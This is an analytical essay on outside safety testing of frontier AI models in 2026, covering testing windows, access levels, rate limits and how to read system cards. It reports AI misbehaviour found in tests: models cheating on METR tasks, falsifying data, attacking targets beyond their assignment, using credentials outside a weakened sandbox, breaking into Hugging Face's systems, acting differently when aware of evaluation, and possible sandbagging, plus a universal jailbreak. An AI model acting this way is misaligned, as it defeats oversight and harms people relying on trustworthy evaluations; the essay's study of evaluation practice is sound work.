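Only METR's window for GPT-5 matches the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. Six cases are too few to establish a trend, especially as the evaluators were doing different work. However, some testers said in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and that he expects the problem to get worse.

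### Agreeing terms and getting access

An evaluation starts with an agreement on which tests the evaluator will run, which versions of the model it will get, who pays and what it may publish. SecureBio asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, refuses funding that depends on its results, and keeps control of its public reports. Developers read the reports before publication and can flag confidential business information for removal, but they can't remove unfavourable findings.

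Other agreements give the developer more power. METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams before publishing its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

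Negotiating these terms for every launch wastes time when the evaluator has two weeks' notice. A standing agreement avoids this without weakening the tests.

Charnock and colleagues divide evaluators' access into three dimensions (access to the model, information about it, and time) and combine these into three levels.

| Level | Model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
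| AL1 | "Black-box": send prompts and read the outputs and chain of thought, with safeguards on or off | Basic facts about training, settings and internal tests, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | "Grey-box": also train the model further on the evaluator's own data and see the probabilities behind its choice of words | Also a detailed account of the developer's testing methods | At least 20 business days | Large gains in capability |
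| AL3 | "White-box": also inspect and alter the model's internal calculations | Also full internal test reports and details of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

By this standard, none of the 2026 windows in the earlier table reaches even AL1, however good the access was in other respects. Charnock and colleagues found no public record of a company giving outside evaluators more than 20 business days, or of an outside evaluator trying white-box methods on a closed model. They think developers could clearly provide AL2 today.

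The three dimensions can partly make up for one another. For example, seeing the probabilities a model assigns to its words gives more precise estimates from fewer runs, which helps when time is short. But an evaluator with four days can't make much use of a thousand pages of internal test reports, and no amount of documentation will reliably reveal a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) to an evaluator who can only send prompts.

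### What a week buys

In eight calendar days, SecureBio ran four tests of expert knowledge on GPT-5.5, a set of tasks in biology and software, and a nine-part protein design exercise. Three biologists also spent a combined 22 hours or so questioning the model. The model outscored every human expert who had taken SecureBio's test of practical virology. SecureBio could work this quickly because it had already written the tests and had scores from experts and earlier models for comparison.

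SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get round the safeguards, so it could not judge how robust they were. The model also refused many of the protein design tasks, even though OpenAI had switched off the filters around it, which left too few answers for firm conclusions.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also provided a "railfree" version, without the outside filters or the learned habit of refusing. SecureBio reports in *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that this version set a new high score on a task about evading DNA order screening, though its method would be inconvenient in practice. The launch version refused the task outright. More time with only the launch version would have produced more refusals, so access to the right version can be more useful than extra days. It is also often easier for a developer to provide.

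SecureBio tested the model's safeguards only after the limited release. It found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best performers on that test refuse more than 90%. Because the release was limited, OpenAI's general customers did not yet have the model, but in an ordinary launch they would have had it before SecureBio tested the safeguards.

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones, build special software or repeat failed tests. They base this on earlier research and discussions with experts, not on an experiment comparing short windows with long ones. The UK AI Security Institute's work on Astra is a partial exception. The institute built a new test from recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects, and OpenAI published the results on launch day. Evaluators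 can do some of this design work before they have access to the model, but they can't find out why it behaved as it did until afterwards.

In the institute's simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions did not mention internet access. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and the institute could not yet say how much that affected Astra's actions. The institute's follow-up experiments were still under way when OpenAI published the card.

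### Elicitation, rate limits and reruns

Elicitation, or getting a model to perform at its best, often takes longer than the first run of a test. A model's score depends partly on its harness, the software that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI explains in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity exercises when the harness condensed earlier work and kept the relevant parts. An evaluator using a simpler harness would have underestimated the model. OpenAI now advises evaluators on how to get the strongest performance from its models and asks them to run at least one baseline in Codex, its own coding agent. This saves time, but evaluators also need to try other methods because the developer may have overlooked effective ones.

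Test results also depend on how much computing the model is allowed to use. The same OpenAI document cites tests by the UK institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Scores were still rising at the highest budget, so the result was a lower bound on what the model could do.

An evaluator may not be able to spend that much before the launch. Testers told Axios that they often shared a single connection to a model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit. Suppose, as an illustration, that an evaluator wants to run 200 tasks ten times each, and that every run takes 2 million tokens. The time needed is

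(200 tasks × 10 runs × 2 million tokens) ÷ 1 million tokens per minute = 4,000 minutes,

or 2.8 days. If four testers share the limit equally, each of them needs 11 days.

SecureBio had six calendar days with Astra. In that time, a tester with a quarter of the limit would complete about five runs of each task instead of ten, making rare successes easier to miss. If a model solves a task once in ten attempts on average, ten runs will include no success 35% of the time, and five runs 59% of the time. Larger token budgets make the problem much worse. At 100 million tokens a run, 100 runs would take seven days with the full limit and 28 days with a quarter of it. Raising the limit uses more of the developer's computing power but does not delay the launch, so it is one of the easier ways to improve a short evaluation.

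Some tests are slow even without a limit. In a supervised OpenAI experiment, Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a browser. Experts then found that the target lacked some of the official version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack. An outside evaluator with three days could have started many such attempts at once, but if it had found a fault in the setup after 41 hours, it would not have had time for another attempt of that length.

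Evaluators also need to read what the model did, because a high score can come from cheating. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After people reviewed the runs and excluded successes that came from exploiting the test, the estimate fell to about six hours.

Retesting safeguards after a fix is also often skipped. The UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work, a single method that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI changed the safeguards and reported that its own testing campaigns confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the institute could not properly test the final version. Its conclusion that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked is slightly too strong,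 because those campaigns also used outside testers, but the institute had found the flaw and was the obvious organisation to check the fix. If a developer schedules outside testing for the last week before launch, every serious finding forces it to either postpone the launch or skip the retest.

Three days can be enough to collect a very large sample. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran one simulated research task on Astra 10,000 times. Astra falsified data in 17 of those runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment, because the testing window was short and Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in about half of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Repeating the same tests would not have solved the second problem.

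### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that good access does not guarantee a firm measurement. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a railfree version, the model's unedited chain of thought, guidance on using Codex, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. This is still black-box access in Charnock and colleagues' terms, but it is far more than a customer gets.

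METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model is expected to complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and records how consistently the model completes each one. The longest tasks matter most when measuring a strong model, because it completes nearly all the short ones.

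GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. It exploited faults in the test environment or broke the rules of a task instead of solving it. The result depended on how METR counted those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
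| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

None of these treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate the model's ability. Counting it as a success rewards a different skill. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

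With more time, METR could have repaired the faulty tasks and rerun them with clearer rules, since it believes that the wording of the instructions and the harness prompts can affect how often a model cheats. More time with the model would not have fixed the shortage of long tasks, because someone has to write those and establish how long they take a person. That work is better done before the next model arrives.

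METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. The time-horizon test did not settle the question, so METR relied on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is probably right, since the Critical level is far above what most of the evidence suggested, but it is less independent than a reader might assume because part of that evidence came from the company under review.

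METR also found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected related incidents in its own use of the model and reported them. METR might become more worried if future models misbehave much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. Finding out whether they had would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which evaluators don't get in ordinary pre-launch testing.

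### Who gets access

Developers mostly choose who tests their models, and an evaluator with access to one flagship model may not get access to the next. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving the UK AI Security Institute access beforehand, the first time the company had left the institute out. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the institute's director told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. The institute did test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released two days later.

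Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the request to ITPro by publication. By November the institute was again testing flagships from both companies before release.

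Testing in sequence could still leave the institute less time to test. If evaluators get 14 days' notice and US authorities use the first ten, the British institute has four days left, even though nobody has refused it access. Missing a model also makes the next evaluation harder, because an institute that did not test Mythos 5.1 before launch has no pre-launch results to compare with those for Mythos 5.2.

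### Staff, money and independence

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Some are growing quickly. SecureBio's AI team, for example, tripled its headcount in 2025 (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, *2025 in Review*). But a larger team doesn't help much if its members have to share the same rate-limited connection. Biologists and security experts with the right skills are also hard to find, particularly if they must have no ties to AI companies.

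Costs are also rising. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a cybersecurity test based on unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, EquiStamp would have to compete with governments to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Charitable funding is unpredictable and insufficient, according to an article in Tech Policy Press, which proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. SecureBio receives public money as part of a group of organisations with a three-year European Commission contract to monitor whether AI makes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats more accessible. Contracts of this length let evaluators hire staff and write tests between launches, which is harder when they are paid per evaluation.

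Evaluators can have conflicts of interest even when developers don't pay them. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator that refuses a four-day window, for example, may get no access. Chan sees short windows and limited access as consequences of this dependence.

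The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has tried to set a voluntary minimum standard, called AEF-1. Evaluators that adopt it disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. The standard also notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio helped write AEF-1, and its disclosure for Astra is a good example of what the standard can achieve, because it told readers that OpenAI had agreed to five days but provided four, and that SecureBio had reduced the scope of its work. But the standard binds only evaluators, so it could not require OpenAI to allow more time.

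### What longer windows cost developers

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues list the risk that evaluators might leak trade secrets or safeguard weaknesses, or carry knowledge from one company to another. The developer's staff also have to set up secure access, answer questions and supervise the work. Testing dangerous models is also risky. In July 2026, during a safety test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An outside evaluator running similar tests needs strong containment too.

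Security is a better reason to limit what outside evaluators can do with a model than to limit how many days they have. Evaluators usually send requests to a model on the developer's own servers, so the model's files never leave the company. Under that arrangement, 20 days of access is probably only slightly riskier than five, but letting evaluators retrain the model or inspect its internals adds more risk. A permanent contact person and standard contracts can reduce the staff time needed to support evaluators.

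Delay is harder to avoid. A 20-business-day window takes up four of the roughly ten weeks between one company's flagship models. Developers will postpone a launch when they consider the risk serious enough, as OpenAI did when it delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks. They have less reason to wait for an outside evaluator whose findings they expect to match their own. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, recommends outside assessments only "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the company.

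A longer window also requires starting with an earlier checkpoint, which may differ more from the released model. Developers can reduce this problem by giving evaluators a late checkpoint while training and safeguard work continue, then reserving the last few days for repeat tests on the release version. SecureBio had a partly similar arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol. It had access to several checkpoints during its assessment and reported results for the one that OpenAI described as representative of the launch version.

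The last few days would not be enough to repeat every test. France's national institute for AI evaluation advises evaluators with limited time to start by identifying which results matter for a decision, according to a summary by UK AISI. If a checkpoint was close to a capability threshold, the evaluator should repeat the tests for that capability. If the developer has just changed the safeguards, the evaluator should repeat the jailbreak tests, starting with the attacks that worked before.

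## Reading a system card before the next one arrives

Reviewers without early access have to work from the system card. Reading one from start to finish takes a few hours, and even a month like November leaves time for that. Checking it takes much longer, because developers change their tests, settings and comparison models from one card to the next.

### Two hours to read

Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards containing about 476,000 words in total, or roughly 21,600 each. They also report an average of 30,700 words for the "system cards" in the collection. That average can cover at most 15 of the 22 documents, because 16 of that length would exceed the total. It presumably excludes the shorter documents that developers call model cards.

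For a full card, the higher figure is the better guide. At 240 words a minute, the reading time is

30,700 words ÷ 240 words per minute ≈ 128 minutes,

or just over two hours. The GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI's longest in the collection, has about 28,000 words according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website from the same group. Anthropic's cards are the longest on average.

The page counts below come from the cards and four other sources: Workroom Productions (2026), a site for software testers; Fortune; the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety; and Mowshowitz's reviews of Fable 5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

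| Model | Year | Length of report | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 2024 | 6 pages of assessment | Workroom Productions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 6 pages | Fortune |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 122 pages | Future of Life Institute |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | More than 200 pages | Workroom Productions |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2026 | 319 pages | Mowshowitz |
| GPT-5.6 | 2026 | At least 79 pages | OpenAI |
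| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 2026 | At least 210 pages | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2026 | 14-page model card and 217-page safety report | Mowshowitz |

System cards have become much longer since 2024, though not with every launch. Anthropic's September card was about 100 pages shorter than its June card. Three flagship models launched between 9 and 17 November. At the average card length, reading all three cards would take about six and a half hours, which is less than a working day.

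### Why checking takes longer

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that scores missing from its main table of content tests are generally not comparable with the new ones, because the company's policies, graders and test data change over time. The older models' scores in the table come from their latest versions, so they may differ from the scores at launch. OpenAI also merged its "hate" and "harassment" tests and renamed "violence" as "gore". A reader searching for the old violence test might conclude that OpenAI had dropped it. OpenAI reported a worse result only in this category, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.708 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.800.

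Sometimes even the developer can't make the comparison. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI forecast how often the model would produce disallowed content in real use. By the time of GPT-5.6, it had real usage data to check the forecast against, but it had changed its method too much for a fair comparison. Such forecasts are among the most useful parts of a card because later evidence can prove them wrong.

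Comparing results across companies is even harder. Campsie and colleagues found that two developers may report scores on the same benchmark but use different versions of it, different tools or different amounts of reasoning.

Suppose a reviewer picks 40 results from a card and spends 20 minutes on each, finding the earlier figure, the settings and the model chosen for comparison. The checking would take more than 13 hours, about six times as long as reading the card. A reviewer with less time has to choose which results to check, so the order of reading matters.

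### A reading order

A reviewer should first identify the exact system behind each result and the card's date. Anthropic tested its September model in two configurations, Mythos 5.1 to show what the model could do and Fable 5.1 to show what the public would get. Some results come from a third, "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Labels can also be wrong. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections and corrected the reasoning effort listed for one of Fable's scores. If the product on sale has no card of its own, as with GPT-5.4 Pro, the reviewer should record that before going further.

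The threshold decisions come next. In the Fable 5.1 card, the chapters on the Responsible Scaling Policy and cybersecurity take up about 45 of the 210 pages. The chapters on general capabilities and the model's own welfare take up another 67, and a reviewer interested in dangerous capabilities can leave those until last. But other chapters also contain relevant results. The chapter on agents, for example, describes a test of how well the helpful-only version could run an online influence campaign. The model scored within the range associated with Anthropic's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. A reader who opened only the chapter on the Responsible Scaling Policy would miss these details.

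For each decision, the reviewer should copy the developer's exact wording. OpenAI was "treating" GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, which it could do without knowing whether the model had reached that level, but it "determined" that GPT-6.2 met the Critical threshold. Google wrote that it could not rule out Gemini 4 Argon "approaching" several thresholds, which leaves open whether the model had crossed them. Definitions can also change. The contents list of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, so "below the threshold" may mean different things in consecutive cards.

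*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* offers a good test for this stage. An outside reader should be able to trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, the claim to the safeguards, and the safeguards to the remaining risk. If any of those links is missing, the reader is relying on the company's judgment.

The third job is to list what has changed or disappeared since the previous card. The quickest way is to compare the two contents lists side by side, which takes minutes and is probably the best use of time in the whole procedure. The GPT-5.6 card has a chapter on bias, a test of whether the model accidentally destroys users' data, and a test of whether it asks for confirmation before acting on a computer. None of these headings appears in the safety and alignment chapters of the original contents list for GPT-6 Astra. The material on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning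 grew from about seven pages to a chapter of about 28. OpenAI may still run the missing tests and have moved or renamed the sections, so the missing headings give the reviewer a short list of things to search for or ask about.

Then the reviewer should check which models the developer chose for comparison. Anthropic put its recent models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a model, and counted how often the models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Help Net Security lists the results.

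| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The rate was 85% lower for Mythos 5.2 than for Mythos 5.1, but almost the same as for Opus 5.5, with a difference of about four scenarios out of 1,800. The first comparison shows progress within the Mythos line, and the second suggests that most of the improvement had reached Anthropic's models by September. Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, so even the large improvement may not carry over fully to real use.

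Anthropic reported all five figures. Google was less consistent in its report on Gemini 4 Argon. Mowshowitz found that the comparison model switched between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro in ways that always put Argon ahead. He thought the clearest case was the results on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. A reviewer can catch this by writing the comparison model next to each score. If the model changes without an explanation, the reviewer can ask for the omitted model's score.

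The outside evaluators' findings come next, and they can be hard to locate. The Future of Life Institute counted two pages on external evaluations in the 122-page Claude 4 card. In the GPT-5.6 card, the UK AI Security Institute's work appears in three places, on alignment, monitoring and safeguards, so searching for evaluators' names works better than looking for a chapter. The reviewer should also read any report an evaluator has published itself. Anthropic wrote in the Fable 5.1 card that METR's findings were "consistent with" its own assessment of automated AI research. That could mean anything from a full replication to a brief test that found no contradiction, and the reviewer can learn which only from METR's account.

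The last step is to note what the developer did not test. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI simulated ordinary use by having Sol answer real past conversations, but it did not do this for the two cheaper models released with Sol. It also left out conversations with images and used data only from people who allowed it. These limits are reasonable and OpenAI disclosed them, but a reader who remembers only "about the same rate of violations as GPT-5.5" could wrongly apply the finding to all three models.

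### Checking one claim in the GPT-6.2 card

OpenAI judged in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol had not. The judgment about Sol deserves more scrutiny because, if it was wrong, OpenAI released a model without recognising that it had reached the threshold, whereas a mistake about Astra would mean OpenAI took precautions it didn't need.

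The name "Sol" can be confusing because METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a flagship, while GPT-6.2 Sol is a cheaper variant.

The evidence is easy to find because the contents list of the GPT-6.2 card separates the tests OpenAI used to assess the High threshold from "additional informational assessments". Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's descriptions of five tests. In the two initial-stage tests, the model has to find out why a past OpenAI experiment failed and write a small program that runs a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip. In the three secondary-stage tests, it has to speed up the training of a small language model, improve an already-trained model within a fixed budget, and build a model for a machine-learning competition.

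These results may not be directly comparable with older ones, since the names of two of the tests, PostTrainBench Lite and MLE-Bench Revised, suggest that they differ from earlier versions. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI softened some of the text's wording about self-improvement on launch day, so two people who read this passage on 17 November may have read different versions.

The most important comparison is between Sol and Astra. They differ substantially on a number of tests, but they are very close on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. OpenAI decided that Astra crossed the threshold and Sol did not, which looks reasonable from the individual research tests but is harder to explain from the index. The individual tests are more relevant to this threshold, so the decision seems more likely right than wrong, but the small gap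 on the index is a reason to ask how far short Sol fell.

Outside evidence helps little here. The evaluators Mowshowitz names for this card worked on biology and cybersecurity. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, rated Astra about equal to Fable 5.2, but that doesn't settle anything about Sol.

All five tests also set a defined problem with a measurable result. None requires the model to choose what to study or to run a research project for weeks, although both abilities would matter a lot if AI sped up AI development. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside OpenAI, but outsiders don't have that experience.

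A reviewer could reasonably record the claim as plausible but unconfirmed, and ask OpenAI what result on which test would have put Sol at High. An error here would probably matter less than usual, because OpenAI applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet to both models. OpenAI's answer would be more useful for assessing the next Sol, which may come closer to the threshold.

### How reviewers cope

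Nobody repeats this exercise for every claim in every card. Reviewers save time in different ways, and each way leaves something out.

Mowshowitz reads system cards for what is new. He published his review of the Fable 5.2 card two days after the launch and gave its section on training one sentence, saying it was not meaningfully different from before. He wrote that he would "gloss over the things that did not much change" in the 319-page Fable 5 card. His speed depends on having read nearly all the earlier cards, so a newcomer can't easily copy it. As with a delta review, a reader who looks only for changes will pass over a section that was unconvincing in June and is still the same in September and November. A reviewer using this method should reread one unchanged section in full at each launch, choosing a different one each time.

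Free Systems, the group behind Campsie and colleagues' collection, condenses the documents into something like a trading card, with the same layout for every model. Its website covers 28 models from nine developers and lets visitors compare them and look for gaps in their safety reporting. This helps readers see which developers publish anything on a subject. But an identical layout can make results look more comparable than they are, because a small card has no room for differences in settings. Condensing also takes time, and the newest models in the index date from September. It has no entries for Gemini 4, Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2.

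Other reviewers start from a fixed list of questions. STREAM, a standard that researchers proposed in 2025 for reporting chemical and biological tests, lists what developers should disclose about what a test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. A checklist like this shows reviewers what a developer left out, and they can reuse it at every launch without having followed the earlier ones. But it can't show whether the developer's conclusion is right, since a developer could fully document a test that was too easy or the wrong one to run.

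Scorecards apply the same idea to whole companies. In its 2025 scorecard, the Future of Life Institute recorded what each company had published on dangerous capabilities, who had tested for them and how many pages each subject received. For Claude 4 it counted 36 pages on frontier risks and 29 on alignment, plus a separate 25-page report on safeguards. This lets a reader compare companies in minutes, and a poor grade may embarrass a company into publishing more. But page counts are a crude measure, and a scorecard published once or twice a year will be several flagship models behind much of the time, so it is more useful for judging a company's habits than its latest model.

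AI models can also read the cards, far faster than people can. Mowshowitz used Claude Opus 4.8 to answer questions about the Fable 5 card and had Fable help with his draft. He could not ask Fable about its own card because its filters interfered. This problem may recur, since cards cover weapons and hacking, which the filters are meant to block.

A model is well suited to comparing contents lists and finding every place where the developer mentions a particular evaluator or configuration. A person can check the answers against the pages in a few minutes. Asking a model whether a card is convincing is riskier, because the model may miss the same problems as the developer's own automated tests. A model from the same company is also hardly an independent reader. Anthropic includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment in both the August risk report and the Fable 5.1 card. These reviews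 may catch mistakes, but they don't replace an outside reader. For anything that affects a conclusion, a reviewer using AI should ask for the page number and read the page.

### Long cards and short ones

Critics have complained both that system cards are too short and that they are too long. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, then published a six-page one in 2025. Fortune reported that an AI governance expert called the card's information on safety testing "meager". Google said that a more detailed technical report would follow. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, called OpenAI's card "a light read" that lacked many things Anthropic's cards contain. Campsie and colleagues complain that cards have become so long and so different from one another that few people can use them.

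Leaving out a finding is a more serious fault than making a system card too long. A team can divide a long card among specialists or search it by computer, but it cannot recover a result that the developer never published. The extra length also adds only hours of reading, while flagships from one company are ten weeks apart.

But a longer report is not always more informative. Mowshowitz welcomed Google's 217 pages on Argon but still found them frustrating, because they often dwelt on the wrong details and gave scores he had no way to interpret. Readers can also miss important findings in a short summary. OpenAI opens the GPT-5.6 card with the six most important things to know. The first item is about cybersecurity, but near its end OpenAI mentions that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions its user had not asked for. A reader skimming the opening sentences would miss this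 separate finding, even though it is on the first page.

Developers could help most by adding a page or two to each card on what has changed since the last one. This section would list every threshold decision with the version tested, every test added, dropped or renamed, and every score that got worse. Their staff already know all this when they write the card, so they could compile it in far less time than each outside reader needs to reconstruct it.

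## Checking a model after launch, and what can still be undone

Readers of a system card have to take its results on trust, but once the model is on sale they can test it themselves. They don't need an invitation to test it or the developer's approval to publish, and they get the version that customers use, including any late changes to the safeguards. However, the safeguards hide part of what the model can do, and people are already using the model when the results arrive.

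### What a customer can test

A customer can measure how well a model does ordinary work, how often it refuses requests and how hard its filters are to get past. Measuring what the model could do without those filters is much harder. When Fable 5's filters block a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A tester who doesn't notice the switch will attribute Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

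Fable 5.2 had a similar problem on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the leaderboard left out nine of the 122 tasks because Fable's runs on them had used a fallback model. If Fable averaged 60% on the other 113, full marks on the missing nine would have raised its average to 63%, and zero marks would have lowered it to 56%. That uncertainty is tolerable for a test of office work. On a test of virology or hacking, the filters might block most of the questions, and readers would learn little about Fable from the score.

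Anthropic launched Fable 5 with limits on how much the model would help with frontier AI development. The system card disclosed the policy, but users were not notified when the limits applied. On 11 June, two days after launch, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company had agreed to make the limits visible after an outcry. While they were hidden, anyone testing Fable 5 on AI research could have mistaken a safeguard for a lack of ability.

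Customers also can't test models that a company keeps for itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. METR studied their effects during an 11-week investigation inside the company. Staff using the strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Self-reports like these are weak evidence of the true gain. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump at Mythos, but that argument fails when the internal models are included.

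### A small team with a standing set of tests

In April 2026, after finding that OpenAI's Pro models had no system cards of their own, Mahajan and a co-author published *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*. They recommended that an existing organisation set up a team of one to three people, with software that could run a large set of existing tests as soon as a model became public. The team would test every major release that lacked a substantive system card, then publish a report on the model's potential for catastrophic misuse and any signs of scheming or other misalignment.

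They suggested starting with four tests:

- ABC-Bench, on biology tasks that a model carries out as an agent
- the Virology Capabilities Test, on practical laboratory knowledge
- Petri, an automated audit that looks for misaligned behaviour
- EVM-Bench, on finding and exploiting flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain

A more ambitious team would also write new tests and examine models' internals for signs of sandbagging, where it had access to them.

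The main obstacle was cost. The critics' accidental run on a Pro model cost $6,000. If each of the four tests cost that much, running them on every flagship would cost about $380,000 a year before salaries, at the recent rate of about 16 launches a year. The real figure could be much lower, since Pro models are unusually expensive and the proposal covers only releases without a proper card. Costs also vary by model. OpenAI estimated that GPT-6.2 Astra cost about 5% as much per task as Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, although it ran Fable at a higher reasoning setting. The critics thought funders would be interested in paying for the computing.

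The proposal was a request for somebody to take on the work, and it isn't clear that anyone has built all of it. Epoch AI and METR each run parts of it, though neither effort is a general safety check. Epoch AI has a standing set of tasks drawn from its own staff's work. METR periodically publishes capability results for public models, most recently in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

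A team would also have to check existing tests before automating them, because it would inherit their faults. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that of eight benchmarks in Epoch's latest round of reviews, one earned a "Verified" grade, three were flawed and four came with too little information for a verdict.

A bigger weakness is the proposed trigger for testing, a missing card. That is a good reason to test a model, but the most consequential flaw of 2026 turned up in Fable 5, which had a 319-page card. A small team could cover both cases by running its cheapest tests on every flagship model and saving the expensive ones for models with poor documentation.

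### How soon independent results arrive

Epoch AI had work-task results for GPT-6.2 Astra by 18 November, the day after its release. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch could move fast because it had already built the tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, published on 26 October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported results for earlier models and said the tasks took more work to evaluate than most standard benchmarks.

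Results more relevant to safety took longer to appear. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, published scores for GPT-6.2 Astra on its own benchmark nine days after launch. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks in 11 fields, including biology, cybersecurity and alignment. But the benchmark includes alignment as a field of valuable work, so a high score there shows that a model is good at alignment work but doesn't show whether the model itself is well behaved.

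A day later, Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model seemed "pretty misaligned to me". He warned of sandbagging and of a tendency to pursue whatever an AI grader would reward, even when the user wanted something else. This is an informed opinion based partly on users' reactions, without a measurement of how often such behavior occurs.

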